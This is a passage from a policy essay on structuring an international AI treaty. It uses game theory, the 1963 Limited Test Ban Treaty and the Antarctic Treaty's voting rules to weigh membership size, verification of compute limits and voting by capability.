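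The favourable results also depend on the model's assumptions that there is only one period and that outsiders never retaliate against the tariffs. Under Nordhaus's scheme, countries would first have to agree to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. He presented the club as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and warned of the danger to the trading system. A more recent paper, *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025), is less optimistic. It uses a model with many industries and global supply chains, and estimates that a club of Nordhaus's kind could achieve 33 to 68 per cent of what the best worldwide carbon price would. In the same model, taxing the carbon in imports without using the tax to penalise countries for staying out achieved 3.4 per cent.

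### When one developer could harm everyone

In the cases discussed so far, each state's restraint helps a little, whatever the others do. Some problems, though, are solved only if every state takes part. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) discusses the eradication of smallpox, which succeeded only because every country stopped the disease from spreading. A single country where it survived could have reinfected the rest. The effort was worth making for most governments if the others made it too.

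The ten-state example becomes a problem of this kind if each state still loses 1 by restraining itself but receives the benefit of 3.5 only when all ten do so. With everyone in, each state still gets 2.50. A state that leaves now gets nothing, because its departure ends the benefit for itself as well, so no state wants to leave and full membership needs no penalty. But if no state is restraining itself, none wants to start alone, since it would lose 1 and gain nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each state will do its part if it is sure enough that the others will do theirs.

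A state would join only if it thought the chance that all nine others would comply was above 1 ÷ 3.5, or 29 per cent. If it were 85 per cent confident in each of them separately, the chance that all nine would comply would be only 0.85⁹, or 23 per cent, so it would stay out. With only one other party, 85 per cent would be more than enough. This is an argument for a small treaty, provided that the states left out can't build the dangerous system themselves. If they can, leaving them out doesn't make anyone safer. The parties that matter are all the states where a developer could cause the harm, and their number will grow as training becomes cheaper.

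Governments disagree about AI, so they may not even be facing the same problem.

| What a government believes | What it would prefer to do | What could bring it into an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional developer adds some risk, and the profits go to whoever develops | Let others hold back | Payments, or penalties for staying out |
| Any unrestrained developer could ruin every country, including its own | Hold back if all the others do | Reliable evidence that the others are complying |
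| The first state to build superintelligence could control it and dominate its rivals | Get there first | A penalty larger than the prize, or proof that the prize is an illusion |
| The danger is exaggerated | Carry on | Benefits that have nothing to do with safety |

MIRI's staff hold the second belief, and their draft makes the most sense for governments that share it. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies is closer to the third belief, since it relies on the leaders gaining an advantage they can use.

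A government could also be somewhere between the two. Suppose it thinks that breaking out of the agreement would win it a prize worth 10, unless the system escaped control, in which case it would lose 50. If *p* is the probability of losing control, it expects to get

10 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p*

from breaking out, compared with 2.5 from staying in. It will stay in if *p* is above 12.5 per cent. With these made-up stakes, a government that put the risk at 20 per cent would keep to the treaty without any threats, while one that put it at 5 per cent would leave as soon as it could. Two governments could read the same research, agree that the danger was real and still make opposite choices. Evidence about the risk could therefore do some of the work of a penalty, if both governments trusted it. Joint testing of advanced models, which the United States and China have begun to discuss, might help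 for this reason, though sharing test methods is a long way from agreeing on *p*.

Governments that fear the same catastrophe may still fail to prevent it if they don't know the threshold at which it begins. *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a laboratory test of this. Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 chips at their own expense, and if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. They could propose targets and make pledges before contributing, but the pledges weren't binding. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

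Most of the groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, while cooperation collapsed in the groups that knew only the range. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference. Knowing the threshold helped because, when a group had exactly the 150 chips it needed, a player who held one back would bring the catastrophe on everyone. When the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, holding back one chip raised the risk by about one percentage point, so players were tempted to let others contribute. In a later experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Cooperation often succeeded when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide.

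That is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows at what level of compute or ability a system would become uncontrollable. A government could accept that superintelligence would be a disaster and still reason that one more training run is very unlikely to be the fatal one. But participants in laboratory experiments play for small sums and can't inspect each other, whereas a treaty can provide for inspections. A treaty can also set a limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, so that members have something definite to watch for. Because the limit would not show where the real danger began, a member might still see little harm in going slightly over it. The treaty would therefore need a penalty to deter members from exceeding the limit.

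Nordhaus mentions a further difficulty with catastrophic thresholds, which he did not model. If many combinations of effort by different states would keep the world on the safe side of the threshold, an agreement might survive one state leaving, but not a series of states leaving and joining as each tried to shift the burden to others. The problem would be less severe for AI if one state could cause the catastrophe alone, because the only safe combination would then be for every state capable of causing it to hold back.

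### Whether more members must mean weaker rules

Supporters of a small treaty often say that every additional member dilutes it. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) made this case. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) explains the argument with eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cooperate. The members vote on one policy for all of them, and the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven states join, they adopt state six's choice, but if only the first five join, they adopt state three's, which is stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore recommended starting with the states most committed to cooperation and admitting others as each becomes willing to accept strict rules.

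Gilligan objects that the result comes from assuming one policy for everyone. Many treaties set different obligations for different members. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, gave each country with a binding target its own limit on emissions. The assumption also oddly means that, in the example of the five willing states, states one and two could pollute more than before and still comply.

In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each member, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. In his five-state example, the wider treaty also produces deeper cuts. Without a treaty, four of the states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.18. The fifth state reduces its emissions only to 1.34, but in exchange the other four make much deeper cuts.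 If the four make a treaty without the fifth, the total is about 3.47, partly because the fifth goes back to emitting 2 and partly because the four cut less when they get nothing from it in return.

Gilligan acknowledges that the fifth state would be better off outside, enjoying the others' cuts, and signs only because the treaty fails if anyone refuses. He assumed that rule to keep free riding out of the model. In the ten-state example, a rule that all ten must ratify would also bring everyone in, since a refusal would leave every state with zero instead of 2.50. But if one state did refuse, the other nine could still get 2.15 each by going ahead without it. They would be strongly tempted to drop the rule, and a state that foresaw this would refuse. Gilligan shows that adding members need not weaken the rules once they have agreed to join, but he does not show how to get them to agree.

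The voting rule may later create a trade-off between adding members and deepening commitments, even if none exists at the start. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines this possibility in the world trading system, which works by consensus. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, some of them highly protectionist, and nobody kept them out to keep the rules strict. But each government that joined later could hold up further tariff cuts by objecting. The two-member council proposed for AI would face the same problem with every seat it added.

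Statistical evidence on environmental treaties gives some support to those who want a wide agreement. In *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared the provisions of more than 200 global treaties with the number of countries that had ratified them. They considered several aspects of depth separately, including how specific the obligations are, whether anyone monitors and enforces them, how members settle disputes, and what help members receive. They found some evidence that specific obligations deter countries from joining, but none that monitoring and enforcement do. Treaties with assistance or dispute settlement procedures tended to have higher participation. The researchers concluded that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members.

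Relying on this result for AI would be risky. The data contain only treaties that governments actually concluded, and negotiators seldom finish a text that they know the important countries will reject. A monitoring clause may also deter no one if the treaty requires little of its members. According to Nordhaus, Barrett reviewed existing treaties and found very few that had made countries invest much more in a global public good than they would have anyway, and those few penalised outsiders. Wide membership combined with monitoring is therefore possible, but the treaties in the sample provide little evidence on whether it would survive a requirement as demanding as a halt to frontier training.

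Gilligan's solution would work better for some obligations in an AI treaty than for others. Members could pay different contributions, receive different amounts of help and accept different inspection schedules according to how much computing power they have, which could make membership worthwhile for states with very different interests. But if one unrestrained developer could harm everyone, the treaty could not offer a reluctant state a higher limit on dangerous training in exchange for signing, as Gilligan's treaty does for its heaviest polluter. All members would need the same limit, and setting it by a vote or by consensus would again raise the concern about dilution. A founding group could set the limit before opening the treaty to others, but it would then have to persuade states to accept a rule they had no part in writing.

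## The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty: three negotiators, open signature

In the summer of 1963 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and then invited all other states to join. Within about two months more than a hundred other governments had signed a text they had not negotiated. The treaty is a precedent for having a few states draft an AI treaty and open it to all, although the small number of negotiators explains less of its success than it seems to.

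### Eight years of talks and ten days in Moscow

Demands for a test ban grew in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with nearly twice the expected force and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Five powers discussed a ban in a UN subcommittee the next year. In October 1958 the three states that then had nuclear weapons began negotiating alone in Geneva, and they suspended their tests while they talked. They adjourned in January 1962 without a finished draft, according to the United Nations' *Developments Since the Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1994). An eighteen-nation disarmament committee then took over and also failed to produce one.

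The main obstacle was underground testing. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion, but a small one looked much like an earthquake, so the Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By 1963 the dispute had narrowed to whether to allow three visits a year or seven. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's later explanation that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Soviet fears of spying also had some basis, since President Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. A government that is behind in AI might refuse inspectors for Khrushchev's reason.

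On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, that he would allow no inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. They saw no use in arguing and replied that their governments would accept a test ban in three environments without inspections. The negotiators initialled a text on 25 July.

The three negotiators built on earlier work when they wrote the treaty in ten days. Britain and the United States had put a draft partial ban before the eighteen-nation committee in August 1962, and according to the State Department history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, long years of discussion had greatly reduced the areas of disagreement.

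### Fewer negotiators or a narrower ban

Governments tried to ban nuclear tests several times, with different numbers of negotiators and different aims.

| Talks | Negotiators | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1958–62 | Soviet Union, UK, US | Ban on all tests, with some narrower Western offers | No treaty |
| Geneva, 1962–63 | Eighteen-nation committee | Full or partial ban | No treaty |
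| Moscow, July 1963 | Soviet Union, UK, US | Ban in three environments | Text in ten days |
| Geneva, 1977–80 | Soviet Union, UK, US | Ban on all tests | No treaty |
| Geneva, 1994–96 | Conference on Disarmament, with dozens of members | Ban on all tests | Text adopted, not yet in force |

The same three states twice failed to agree on a full ban, so a small group was not enough to secure one. Leaving out underground tests mattered more, because it removed the issue on which neither side would give way. It also meant the founders gave up little. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who considered continued testing essential, accepted the treaty on conditions that included further testing.

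But a narrow ban wasn't enough by itself either. The United States had proposed one in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev turned it down until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China. In a cable of 18 July (*Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*), Harriman guessed that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join so that China would be alone in refusing. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would hold back China's nuclear programme. The two rivals therefore shared a reason to want many countries to sign the treaty, though they didn't want to negotiate it with them.

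The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that a large conference can finish a treaty with far more demanding rules than the 1963 one. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes those talks as essentially a process of reconciling fewer than 25 of the negotiating parties.

### What the founders kept

The text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), has five articles. Article I contains the ban, which also covers underground explosions whose radioactive debris crosses a border. Each party must also refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a prohibited explosion anywhere, so it may not help a non-party carry one out. An AI treaty could use similar wording to stop members from renting out data centres for training runs that the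 treaty bars them from carrying out themselves.

Article III opened the treaty to all states. Other governments began signing on 8 August, three days after the founders, and a state that had not signed before the treaty entered into force could accede at any time. Entry into force required only the three founders' ratifications, so no other government could delay it. The treaty entered into force on 10 October.

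Under Article II, any party may propose an amendment, and the founders must call a conference if a third of the parties ask for one. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all three founders, so each founder has a veto. Once a majority has ratified the amendment, again including all three founders, it binds every party, even those that voted against it.

A party could leave the treaty on three months' notice, under the same "extraordinary events" test as in the two MIRI-linked AI drafts. The negotiators had particular countries outside the talks in mind. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* records Hailsham's remark that the Soviets had stated a reservation about France and the Americans one about China.

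### Three places to sign

A depositary keeps a treaty's original text and receives other states' ratifications. Most treaties have one, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty has three: London, Moscow and Washington. The United States did not recognise East Germany, and the Soviet Union did not recognise Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan, which Washington treated as the government of China. With three depositaries, both governments could join through a capital that recognised them.

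The arrangement nearly held up the treaty on the last day of negotiations. Harriman's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* describes giving the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, a letter with a procedure for unrecognised governments. Gromyko replied with a letter rejecting any ratification by Chiang. Harriman said that holding such a letter would make his position in the Senate impossible, so each man took back his own letter. Gromyko then offered an understanding that they would not exchange in writing. Moscow would refuse Chiang's ratification but would not publicly dispute Washington's right to accept it, and Washington could treat governments it didn't recognise in the same way.

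Harriman's team telephoned the White House for approval. According to Harriman's *Personal Notes on Meeting with Gromyko, July 25*, the operator in New York first told them that there was no such person as McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. Once they reached him, Bundy consulted the president and gave consent within minutes. This is the best evidence that a small group helped, because eighteen delegations probably would not have agreed to leave such a question unwritten, or settled it in an evening. There was still friction among the three negotiators, as Hailsham was angry that Harriman had not shown him the letter beforehand.

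*The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (Schwelb, 1964) counted 105 governments that signed besides the founders, 80 of them in all three capitals. Thirteen signed only in Washington, including those of Taiwan and South Vietnam, while East Germany and two Soviet republics signed only in Moscow. The lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger objected that a depositary couldn't deny that East Germany was a state and also claim that the treaty bound it. The ambiguity was still useful because it let both superpowers report wide membership without conceding anything on recognition.

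The arrangement would be harder to use for Taiwan in an AI treaty. The Soviet Union rejected Chiang's government but had no claim to the island, whereas Beijing claims it and would probably be a founder of the treaty. Hailsham suggested another solution, under which an unrecognised government would declare itself bound but would not become a party or vote on amendments. Scher and colleagues now propose something similar for Taiwan.

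### Who signed and who kept testing

By 10 October 1963 the treaty had 108 signatories, including the founders, and only about ten of the UN's 111 members had not signed. Ratification took longer. Schwelb reports that only 28 signatories besides the founders had ratified by 20 February 1964. The United Nations counted 122 parties in June 1994.

Most of the states that joined the treaty had no nuclear tests to give up. It immediately led three governments to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they continued underground. Of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests conducted by mid-1994, only 579 came before the treaty. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. UNIDIR argues that it also weakened public pressure for a full ban by putting the tests out of sight.

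The plan to isolate China also failed. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had told Harriman that if "all 130 countries" joined, pressure from developing countries, especially in Africa, would be extremely great. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 anyway. By Burr and Montford's count, it carried out 22 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

France was already a nuclear power in 1963, and Khrushchev's draft named it as an original party. He agreed to remove it once Harriman accepted that France should join later. The U.S. Department of State's *July 1963*, a list of documents from that month, includes a memorandum to Kennedy on offering nuclear assistance to President de Gaulle, probably as an inducement to join. France never joined, and it carried out about 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, the last in 1974, before switching to underground tests. The French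 and Chinese governments both regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy because its founders had finished their own most useful atmospheric tests before banning such tests for others.

None of the founders withdrew in response to the French and Chinese tests, even though they had written the exit clause with those two countries in mind. Both countries were far behind, and their tests didn't threaten the founders' lead. An AI treaty might not survive so easily if outsiders could overtake its members by training their own models.

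### France and its public promise

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, over its nuclear tests. UNIDIR notes that they cited the 1963 treaty, although France was not a party. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not appear. It also ignored the court's interim order against tests that dropped fallout on the two countries.

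During 1974, however, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. In December the court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France. A government that makes a public promise and intends to be bound must keep it, even if no other state has accepted the promise or given anything in return. Because Australia and New Zealand now had what they wanted, the judges found nothing left to decide. They never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was illegal, or whether the ban had become customary law that bound even states outside the treaty.

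France's promise to stop testing covered only tests in the atmosphere. When France announced more underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen the case, but the judges refused because the 1974 judgment concerned atmospheric tests.

A government that won't join an AI treaty could still bind itself in this way, for example by publicly promising not to train above a stated limit. Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI would be a much weaker basis for a binding commitment, because he was only describing a conversation.

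### The 1991 attempt at a full ban

The founders' veto became important 25 years after the treaty was signed. In August 1988 Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia proposed extending the ban to underground tests. By March 1989 a third of the parties had asked for a conference, so the founders had to call one. It met in New York in January 1991, with 100 of the 117 parties present.

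A majority of those present favoured the amendment as the quickest way to end testing, but the United States had already told them that it would block any amendment. Opponents argued that a short addition to the treaty couldn't deal properly with the verification of underground tests. This was a serious objection, because every earlier attempt to end testing had failed over verification. The conference reached no decision on the amendment. It voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to let its president continue consultations, with Britain and the United States voting against.

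Removing the veto wouldn't necessarily have produced a full ban. If the majority had been able to impose one, the United States could have left on three months' notice and regained the right to test in the atmosphere. It probably wouldn't have signed in 1963 without the veto. But the veto let the founders indefinitely put off a goal they had written into the treaty's preamble, and the other parties could do little except embarrass them.

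The Conference on Disarmament negotiated a separate treaty from 1994 to 1996, this time with a worldwide monitoring system and on-site inspections. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states with nuclear programmes or capabilities ratify it, so any one of them can delay it. At the end of 2008, nine had not ratified, including China and the United States.

### What can be seen from outside

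The founders could do without inspectors in 1963 because they had banned tests only where, as Schwelb puts it, "detection from outside the territory of the testing state is possible". Aircraft could collect debris, and distant instruments could pick up the blast. A 1958 conference of experts had estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, but only 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

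Soon afterwards, the US Air Force produced new data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than previously thought, which strengthened the American demand for inspections. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Governments negotiating over AI should let outside experts check such estimates before using them to decide whether to insist on inspections.

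Only the equipment used for AI training can be seen from a distance, because training leaves no debris as an atmospheric nuclear test does. The amount of equipment depends on the treaty's compute limit. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days would take about 29,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 40 megawatts at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. Satellites can photograph a data centre of that size, along with its cooling plant and electricity supply. At the MIRI-linked drafts' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, and the machines would fit in one room.

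Satellite pictures also can't show whether a building full of chips is training a new model or answering customers' questions. An AI treaty that relied on distant observation alone, as the 1963 treaty did, could therefore restrict the construction of very large data centres but not their use. Developers might respond by spreading their training over smaller sites, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. To limit training, members would need inspectors, monitoring devices on the chips or access to company records, and they would have to settle the kind of dispute the negotiators in Moscow avoided.

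## The Antarctic Treaty: a vote for states that do the research

Every party to the Limited Test Ban Treaty can vote on amendments, although the three founders can block them. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, half of the parties have no vote. Any member of the United Nations may join, but a state that joins must do substantial scientific research in Antarctica before it can take part in decisions. An AI treaty could similarly tie votes to capability, but this would be riskier because it would give states a reason to build the systems the treaty is meant to limit.

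### Two classes of party

Twelve states signed the treaty, including the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, Argentina, Japan and South Africa. Seven of them claimed territory in Antarctica. The treaty put these claims on hold and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes. The signatories are called consultative parties because they have the right to make decisions at the treaty's consultative meetings, and they keep this right even if they stop doing research.

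A state that accedes has the same right only "during such times" as it shows its interest in Antarctica by conducting substantial scientific research there. Article IX(2) gives two examples, setting up a scientific station and sending an expedition. The other parties must obey the treaty but have no part in decisions. They couldn't attend the meetings until 1983, according to *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty* (Pannatier, 1994).

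The consultative parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In May 2026 most of them wanted special protection for emperor penguins, which conservation scientists had just declared endangered. China opposed the proposal with Russia's support, and it failed (The Straits Times, *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*, 2026).

| Year | States that gained a vote | Total with a vote |
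|---|---|---|
| 1961 | The twelve signatories, when the treaty took effect | 12 |
| 1977 | Poland | 13 |
| 1981 | West Germany | 14 |
| 1983 | Brazil, India | 16 |
| 1985 | China, Uruguay | 18 |
| 1987 | East Germany, Italy | 20 |
| 1988 | Spain, Sweden | 22 |
| 1989 | Finland, Peru, South Korea | 25 |
| 1990 | Ecuador, Netherlands | 26, after German unification |
| Since then | Bulgaria, Ukraine, Czechia | 29 |

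The treaty now has 58 parties, 29 of them with a vote, according to *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026). Czechia was the last to gain a vote, in 2014. In theory an acceding state loses its vote if its research lapses, but this doesn't seem to happen. Apart from East Germany, every state that had gained a vote by 1993 still had it in 2024.

### How states passed the research test

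Poland joined in 1961 and first asked for a vote in 1977, after it had built a permanent station. The treaty didn't say who should judge whether a state's research was substantial. Britain wanted the existing voters to admit new ones. The United States argued that a state which did the research already had the right to vote, and that the others could only acknowledge it. *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* (Shibata, 2024) reports that the American view prevailed, but with the condition that all the consultative parties had to agree that the applicant had met the test. Each of them therefore gained a veto over new voters, although the text of the treaty doesn't mention one.

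For years the consultative parties normally expected an applicant to have a permanent station, and they did not accept joint expeditions as enough. A station was very expensive for a developing country, and the lawyer F. M. Auburn argued that this discouraged such countries from joining at all, since they would have no say in decisions. Shibata's list of parties from August 2024 gives his argument some support, because South Africa was the only African country on it, with or without a vote.

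The consultative parties relaxed the test when they had a political reason to. Brazil and India had no stations when they applied, but both gained a vote in September 1983, India less than four weeks after joining the treaty. Pannatier thinks the level of research by Poland and West Germany was significantly higher than that of later applicants such as Brazil, India and China. Uruguay, Peru and Ecuador did modest research, but Argentina and Chile backed them.

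In 1989 the consultative parties could not agree on whether to give Ecuador or the Netherlands a vote. Ecuador opened a station on Greenwich Island the following March and had its vote by November. The Netherlands gained a vote on the same day as Ecuador without having a station, based on its research and a plan to rent part of Poland's station.

The station requirement also caused problems in Antarctica. Governments overcrowded the places that were easiest to reach, mainly the South Shetland Islands, which threatened the local environment. Pannatier doubted how productive some of the science was, and he cites two scholars, Joyner and Ewing, who called the voting rule an "artificial stimulus" to build. The rule rewarded a fairly harmless activity, but states still did too much of it in the wrong places. Accepting the Netherlands without a station was a way to correct this.

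### Why Canada and Belarus are still waiting

Belarus asked for a vote in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Both were still waiting after the latest consultative meeting, in Hiroshima in May 2026.

Belarus has a seasonal station in Antarctica and has asked for a vote. Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center said that Ukraine, which already has a vote, blocked the request in 2024 because of Belarus's support for Russia's war against Ukraine and its work with scientific institutions in occupied Crimea. That year's official report recorded that many parties thought agreement impossible "under current political circumstances", while others criticised the quality of Belarusian science.

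Canada has the opposite scientific profile. Canadians have written or co-written more than 100 Antarctic papers a year since 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the Antarctic*, but Canada has no station there. Russia and China questioned whether this amounted to substantial research. In early 2025 Canada sent a naval ship to the Southern Ocean for the first time, and scientists joined it in Chile for a research mission, as the Government of Canada's *Canadian Scientists are Getting on Board in the Antarctic region* (2025) announced. Canada still did not gain a vote at that year's meeting or the next.

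The requests from Canada and Belarus are formally separate, but Ferrada describes how opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely. Japan asked the parties to judge each application on its merits, but they reached no consensus on Canada, Belarus or a third applicant, Türkiye, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). The former US diplomat Evan Bloom reports in *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* that India objected to Türkiye, so the rivalry over Ukraine doesn't explain all the opposition. Colombia also applied, but a procedural problem delayed its request. The parties will meet again in South Korea in May 2027.

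Shibata considers the legal case for refusing Belarus on political grounds extremely weak. Ukraine and some European governments cited the treaty's peaceful purposes and its reference to the UN Charter, which forbids aggression. If that is a valid reason, he warns, a consultative party could reject almost any future applicant by alleging that it had violated the Charter. The argument is also unfair to applicants, because Russia, which started the war, keeps its vote permanently. Shibata proposes allowing the objection only when one consultative party attacks another and the applicant actively helps the attacker.

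### Malaysia's campaign at the United Nations

The strongest challenge to this system came from outside the treaty. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, criticised the system at the UN General Assembly in 1982, and from 1983 the Assembly debated the "Question of Antarctica" every year. The consultative parties were negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica at the time, so the dispute was partly over who would share in any mineral wealth.

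Malaysia's ambassador, Zain-Azraai, complained that only the consultative parties could make decisions, that they claimed the right to regulate everything done in Antarctica, and that no other body could review their decisions. Malaysia and other developing countries argued that the continent was part of the common heritage of mankind. Some critics wanted to replace the treaty with a universal regime like the one the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created for the deep seabed. Many members also wanted South Africa, then under apartheid, excluded from the meetings.

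The consultative parties kept control over decisions, and many of them refused to take part in the Assembly's votes on Antarctica. But they invited the parties without a vote to their 1983 meeting, and made the invitation permanent two years later. They published more of their documents and let international organisations attend as observers. They also gave votes to Brazil and India in the year the UN debate began, and to China two years later. Pannatier interprets the admission of leading developing countries as a way to weaken the criticism.

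The consultative parties, which are the states that vote, became more representative of the world's population when China, India and Brazil joined them. In 2021 they had 55 per cent of that population, according to the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*. Without those three countries, the figure would have been about 17 per cent.

The mining dispute ended in 1991, when the consultative parties agreed to a protocol that bans mining in Antarctica. Australia and France had refused to ratify an earlier convention that would have allowed it. Apartheid ended soon afterwards, which removed another grievance. From 1994 the General Assembly adopted its Antarctic resolutions without a vote, and after 2005 it stopped scheduling debates on the subject. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 and still has no vote.

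Malaysia never got its universal regime, but its campaign probably made the consultative parties open their meetings and admit large developing countries sooner. It had less effect on secrecy. The rules require the opening session to be public, yet most of it has usually taken place behind closed doors (Daily Maverick, *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, 2026). There was some progress after the Hiroshima meeting, when the minutes came out in less than a month, possibly a record (Walters, *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, 2026).

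The founders of a small AI treaty could expect a similar campaign and might respond the same way, by giving votes to a few populous countries. That would be harder if each new voting member could veto decisions. The founders also could not count on a concession like the mining ban to calm critics, because outsiders would still fear harm from AI and want a share of its profits.

### If frontier training earned a vote

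Pannatier defends the research test by arguing that decisions about Antarctica should rest with states that know the place and work there. He adds that the consultative parties had kept Antarctica peaceful for more than thirty years. The Swiss lawyer Lucius Caflisch had argued in 1992 that separating voters from non-voters might have been justified while activity in Antarctica was mainly scientific, but had become discriminatory as matters such as protecting the environment grew more important. His objection would apply even more strongly to AI. A government needs experts to judge a technical limit on training, but even a state with no frontier developer has an interest in whether the limit protects its people.

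A capability test would also encourage states to acquire the capability. Suppose that a treaty gave a vote to any state where a developer had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. About 29,000 H100 chips could do this in a hundred days, and at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour for each chip they would cost

29,000 × 24 × 100 × $2.50 ≈ $174 million

Staff, data and failed attempts would add to the cost, but dozens of governments could afford the total. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, the chips would cost under $2 million, and qualifying for a vote would cost less than most embassies do.

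Few governments would train a frontier model just to get a vote, and profit and military advantage are much stronger motives. But the vote would give ministers who wanted a national model another argument for it, and a state might hurry to qualify before the treaty took effect.

Copying the words "during such times" would also punish the restraint that the treaty was supposed to produce, because a state that had earned its vote by training frontier models would lose it by stopping. Founders with permanent votes would not face this problem.

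If the treaty banned frontier training altogether, no member could qualify after joining, and the incentive would then act on states still outside. Scher and colleagues expect council seats to go to states with power or leverage over AI development, so a government that wanted a seat might build up its own AI industry before negotiating its entry. Each state that did so would make the halt harder to achieve.

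### Other ways to earn a vote

Drafters could instead reward work that makes the treaty more useful, such as safety research. The treaty could measure spending on this research as a share of national income so that small countries could qualify. Deciding what counts as safety research would be difficult, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, and a government could relabel ordinary AI research to reach the target. Publications would be harder to fake than budgets, but Canada's experience shows that existing voters can dismiss a long list of papers if the rules let them ask for something else.

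Inspection capacity looks like a better test. A state could earn its vote by supplying trained inspectors, running a laboratory that examines chips, or paying for monitoring equipment. These contributions would help the treaty even if a government made them only to gain influence. Inspectors need to understand frontier training, and some could take that knowledge home, so the treaty would have to limit what each of them saw. The cost would keep some countries out unless several could qualify together. The Antarctic parties used to discount joint expeditions, but an AI treaty could let a regional group share an inspection team and a vote.

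A test based on control of the chip supply would give votes to the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose cooperation the treaty needs anyway. Taiwan would qualify too, if the drafters could find a form of membership that China accepted. But a vote for every producer would also give governments another reason to subsidise new ones, which would make chip controls less practical. Belfield found that these controls are practical partly because so few companies make the essential equipment. Chip factories are slow and expensive to build, so the effect would probably be small. The treaty could reduce it further by basing the vote on enforcing export controls and reporting sales, not on the amount produced.

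Any of these tests could end in the same deadlock as Canada's request if every existing voter had to agree that an applicant had passed. An AI treaty could state the conditions in numbers, have its technical staff certify that a state had met them, and then give that state a vote automatically unless, say, two-thirds of the existing voters objected. Under that rule, India alone could not have kept Türkiye out. The United States and China might refuse to sign a treaty that let in new voters against their wishes, particularly if decisions required consensus. They would have less to fear if members decided on inspections and budgets by majority vote, but any change to the training limit still needed both founders' consent.

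## The nuclear order: a 1967 cut-off date and a suppliers' club

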